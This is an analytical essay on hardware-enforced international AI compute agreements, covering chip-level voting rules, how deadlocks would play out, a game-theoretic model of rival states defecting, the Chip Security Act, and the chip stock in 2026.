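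Major powers would probably insist on a veto of this kind, because a country can break a treaty in a day but would have to replace its chips to escape a hostile rule built into them. Hardware enforcement therefore makes a vote more effective, but it also makes joining more dangerous for the countries whose participation matters most.

Aarne and Petrie think a state might still accept a supermajority rule if it was unsure whether it would be the one others wanted to restrain. Suppose a state would lose four times as much from a vote that restrained its own dangerous lead as it would gain from a vote that restrained another country's. It should accept the rule if its chance of becoming the leader is below 20 percent. One of nine equally placed states has an 11 percent chance and would accept, but the United States could hardly put its own chance below 20 percent in 2026.

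### What happens when nobody can agree

Expiry keeps everyone on the latest rules, but it means that every failed negotiation causes a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to soften this, and each changes who benefits from a deadlock.

| Arrangement | Result of a deadlock | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | All the chips stop | States that want a halt, or depend least on these chips |
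| Extension | The current rules continue | States that like the current rules |
| Baseline | Large training runs stop, but small or approved uses continue | States that use AI but do not develop it |
| Rules that can only loosen | The current limits continue | At first, the most cautious states |
| Limits on future rules | Protected terms stay as the founders wrote them | States that those terms favor |

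An extension should need fewer signatures than a new rule, because otherwise a single approver could threaten to shut down everybody's chips. The right number is hard to choose when there are only three approvers. If an extension needs two signatures, any two approvers can refuse and make demands of the third. If it needs only one, a state could extend an old rule for itself after agreeing to a stricter one. The paper suggests a technical check to stop a state from signing both, but leaves the details to further research.

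A baseline is a restrictive set of rules that takes over when the current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips and large-scale use of models that states have already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. A baseline would make k-of-n voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could fall back on it instead of installing the new rule, but major states would probably still refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely. Nobody could force owners to install a correction to the baseline, so a model's approval would stand even if the model later proved dangerous.

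States could instead start with very strict rules and only ever loosen them. Updates would be optional, and owners would install the ones that gave them more freedom. This approach might suit the period after a serious accident, when chips could block all large computations except those that states had come to consider safe. Weitzman made it easier to weaken the sunshade than to strengthen it. Here, by contrast, tightening a limit would be impossible, so a mistaken exception would be permanent. The limits would also weaken as better algorithms got more out of each FLOP, and a deadlock would eventually favor the states most willing to take risks.

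Finally, the first rules could forbid certain later ones. Most governments would want a ban on rules that disadvantage a particular country, but such a ban is very hard to express in software. A ban on removing a member's key seems more practical.

### Whether two rivals would stay in

Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival states or blocs would keep an agreement of this kind. If both cooperate, each receives 1. If one defects, the other soon finds out and they race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise one side wins and receives W, and the loser receives 0. If the first to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability q, neither side gains by defecting as long as

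W(1 − p)q < 1

The table shows how large q can be before defection pays.

| Value of winning, W | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

The paper's main example uses a W of 1.5 and a p of 10 percent, so a state would defect only if it expected to win about three times out of four. The 10 percent is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. The paper assumes the danger would be higher without coordination. Its choice of W has less support and affects the result more. If winning is worth three times as much as cooperation, a state would defect even with an equal chance of winning, at all three levels of danger.

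The paper also says that no lead, however large, would justify defection if p is above 1/W. Its own inequality implies that p should instead be above 1 − 1/W. The two conditions differ considerably when winning is very valuable. If W is 3 and p is 40 percent, the agreement is safe by the paper's condition, but a state certain to beat its rival would expect 1.8 from defecting.

A country that is already ahead must also decide whether to join. With the values in the main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would stay out, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if its rival offered concessions.

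The paper acknowledges that its model is simple. The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it would to many governments. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 percent. The model also allows only complete cooperation or complete defection, and leaves out the possibility that a state far ahead could slow down to make the race safer.

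For a voting rule, the larger omission is that the value of cooperation is fixed at 1 for both sides, no matter who wins the votes. A state that expects the others to outvote it might value the agreement at 0.8, and the limit would then be 59 percent. Giving that state a veto could keep it in the agreement, but would cause more deadlocks.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that devices that only report what chips have done would probably support a more stable agreement than devices that enforce rules. If one side breaks a reporting agreement, the other can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, but if one side escapes enforced rules, the other is still bound by them and may take longer to catch up. This is a substantial argument against using the chips to enforce votes, although enforced rules would protect better against a state that could do great damage before anyone responded.

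### The hardware in late 2026

The goal in the technical volume was to have the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty were also the least developed. Chips that could securely count their own FLOP still needed research and had no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely.

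The Chip Security Act, a much simpler proposal in the US Congress, would require checks on whether exported AI chips had reached forbidden destinations. The version a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March does not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic audits at the customer's site could satisfy it, as Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

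The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location checks could give governments some experience with verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says export controls could test methods for later international agreements, though they detect violations but do not enforce rules by themselves. The American bill also leaves the decisions to one government and does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

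Even finished devices would at first control only a small part of the world's computing power. About 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections, and hope owners would return some chips to have the devices added.

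The remaining chips would gradually become too old for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in devices would displace the others 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began serious work. If they began in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, a lockdown would hurt a country with many older chips less than one that relied on new ones, so the first country would find it easier to refuse its signature. States would also have to use ordinary negotiation to settle which new chips must carry the device, because a country able to make its own chips could leave it out.

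### Military and intelligence sites

Petrie and colleagues think military data centers could use the devices too. A site could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short signed statement, for example that no training run there had exceeded the limit. To reduce fears of hidden access, the designs would be public, and rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same chip. The chip would work only if both processors agreed.

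This might persuade a government that the devices would not reveal its secrets, but it would not remove the larger objection that an army's chips could stop working if foreign governments refused to sign. A security exception would help only if the states wrote it into the software. If that exception let each state unlock its own military chips, the vote would no longer cover military training runs.

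A better compromise would be a generous baseline that let armies keep running their existing models during a deadlock but still required signatures for new training runs above the limit. If the United States and China were both approvers, they would then need each other's approval for their largest military runs. Neither seems likely to accept that while it believes it can win a race. Devices that only report would be easier to accept for military runs, since no foreign government could use them to switch anything off, but a state that lost a vote could then go ahead with the run, though the others would know.
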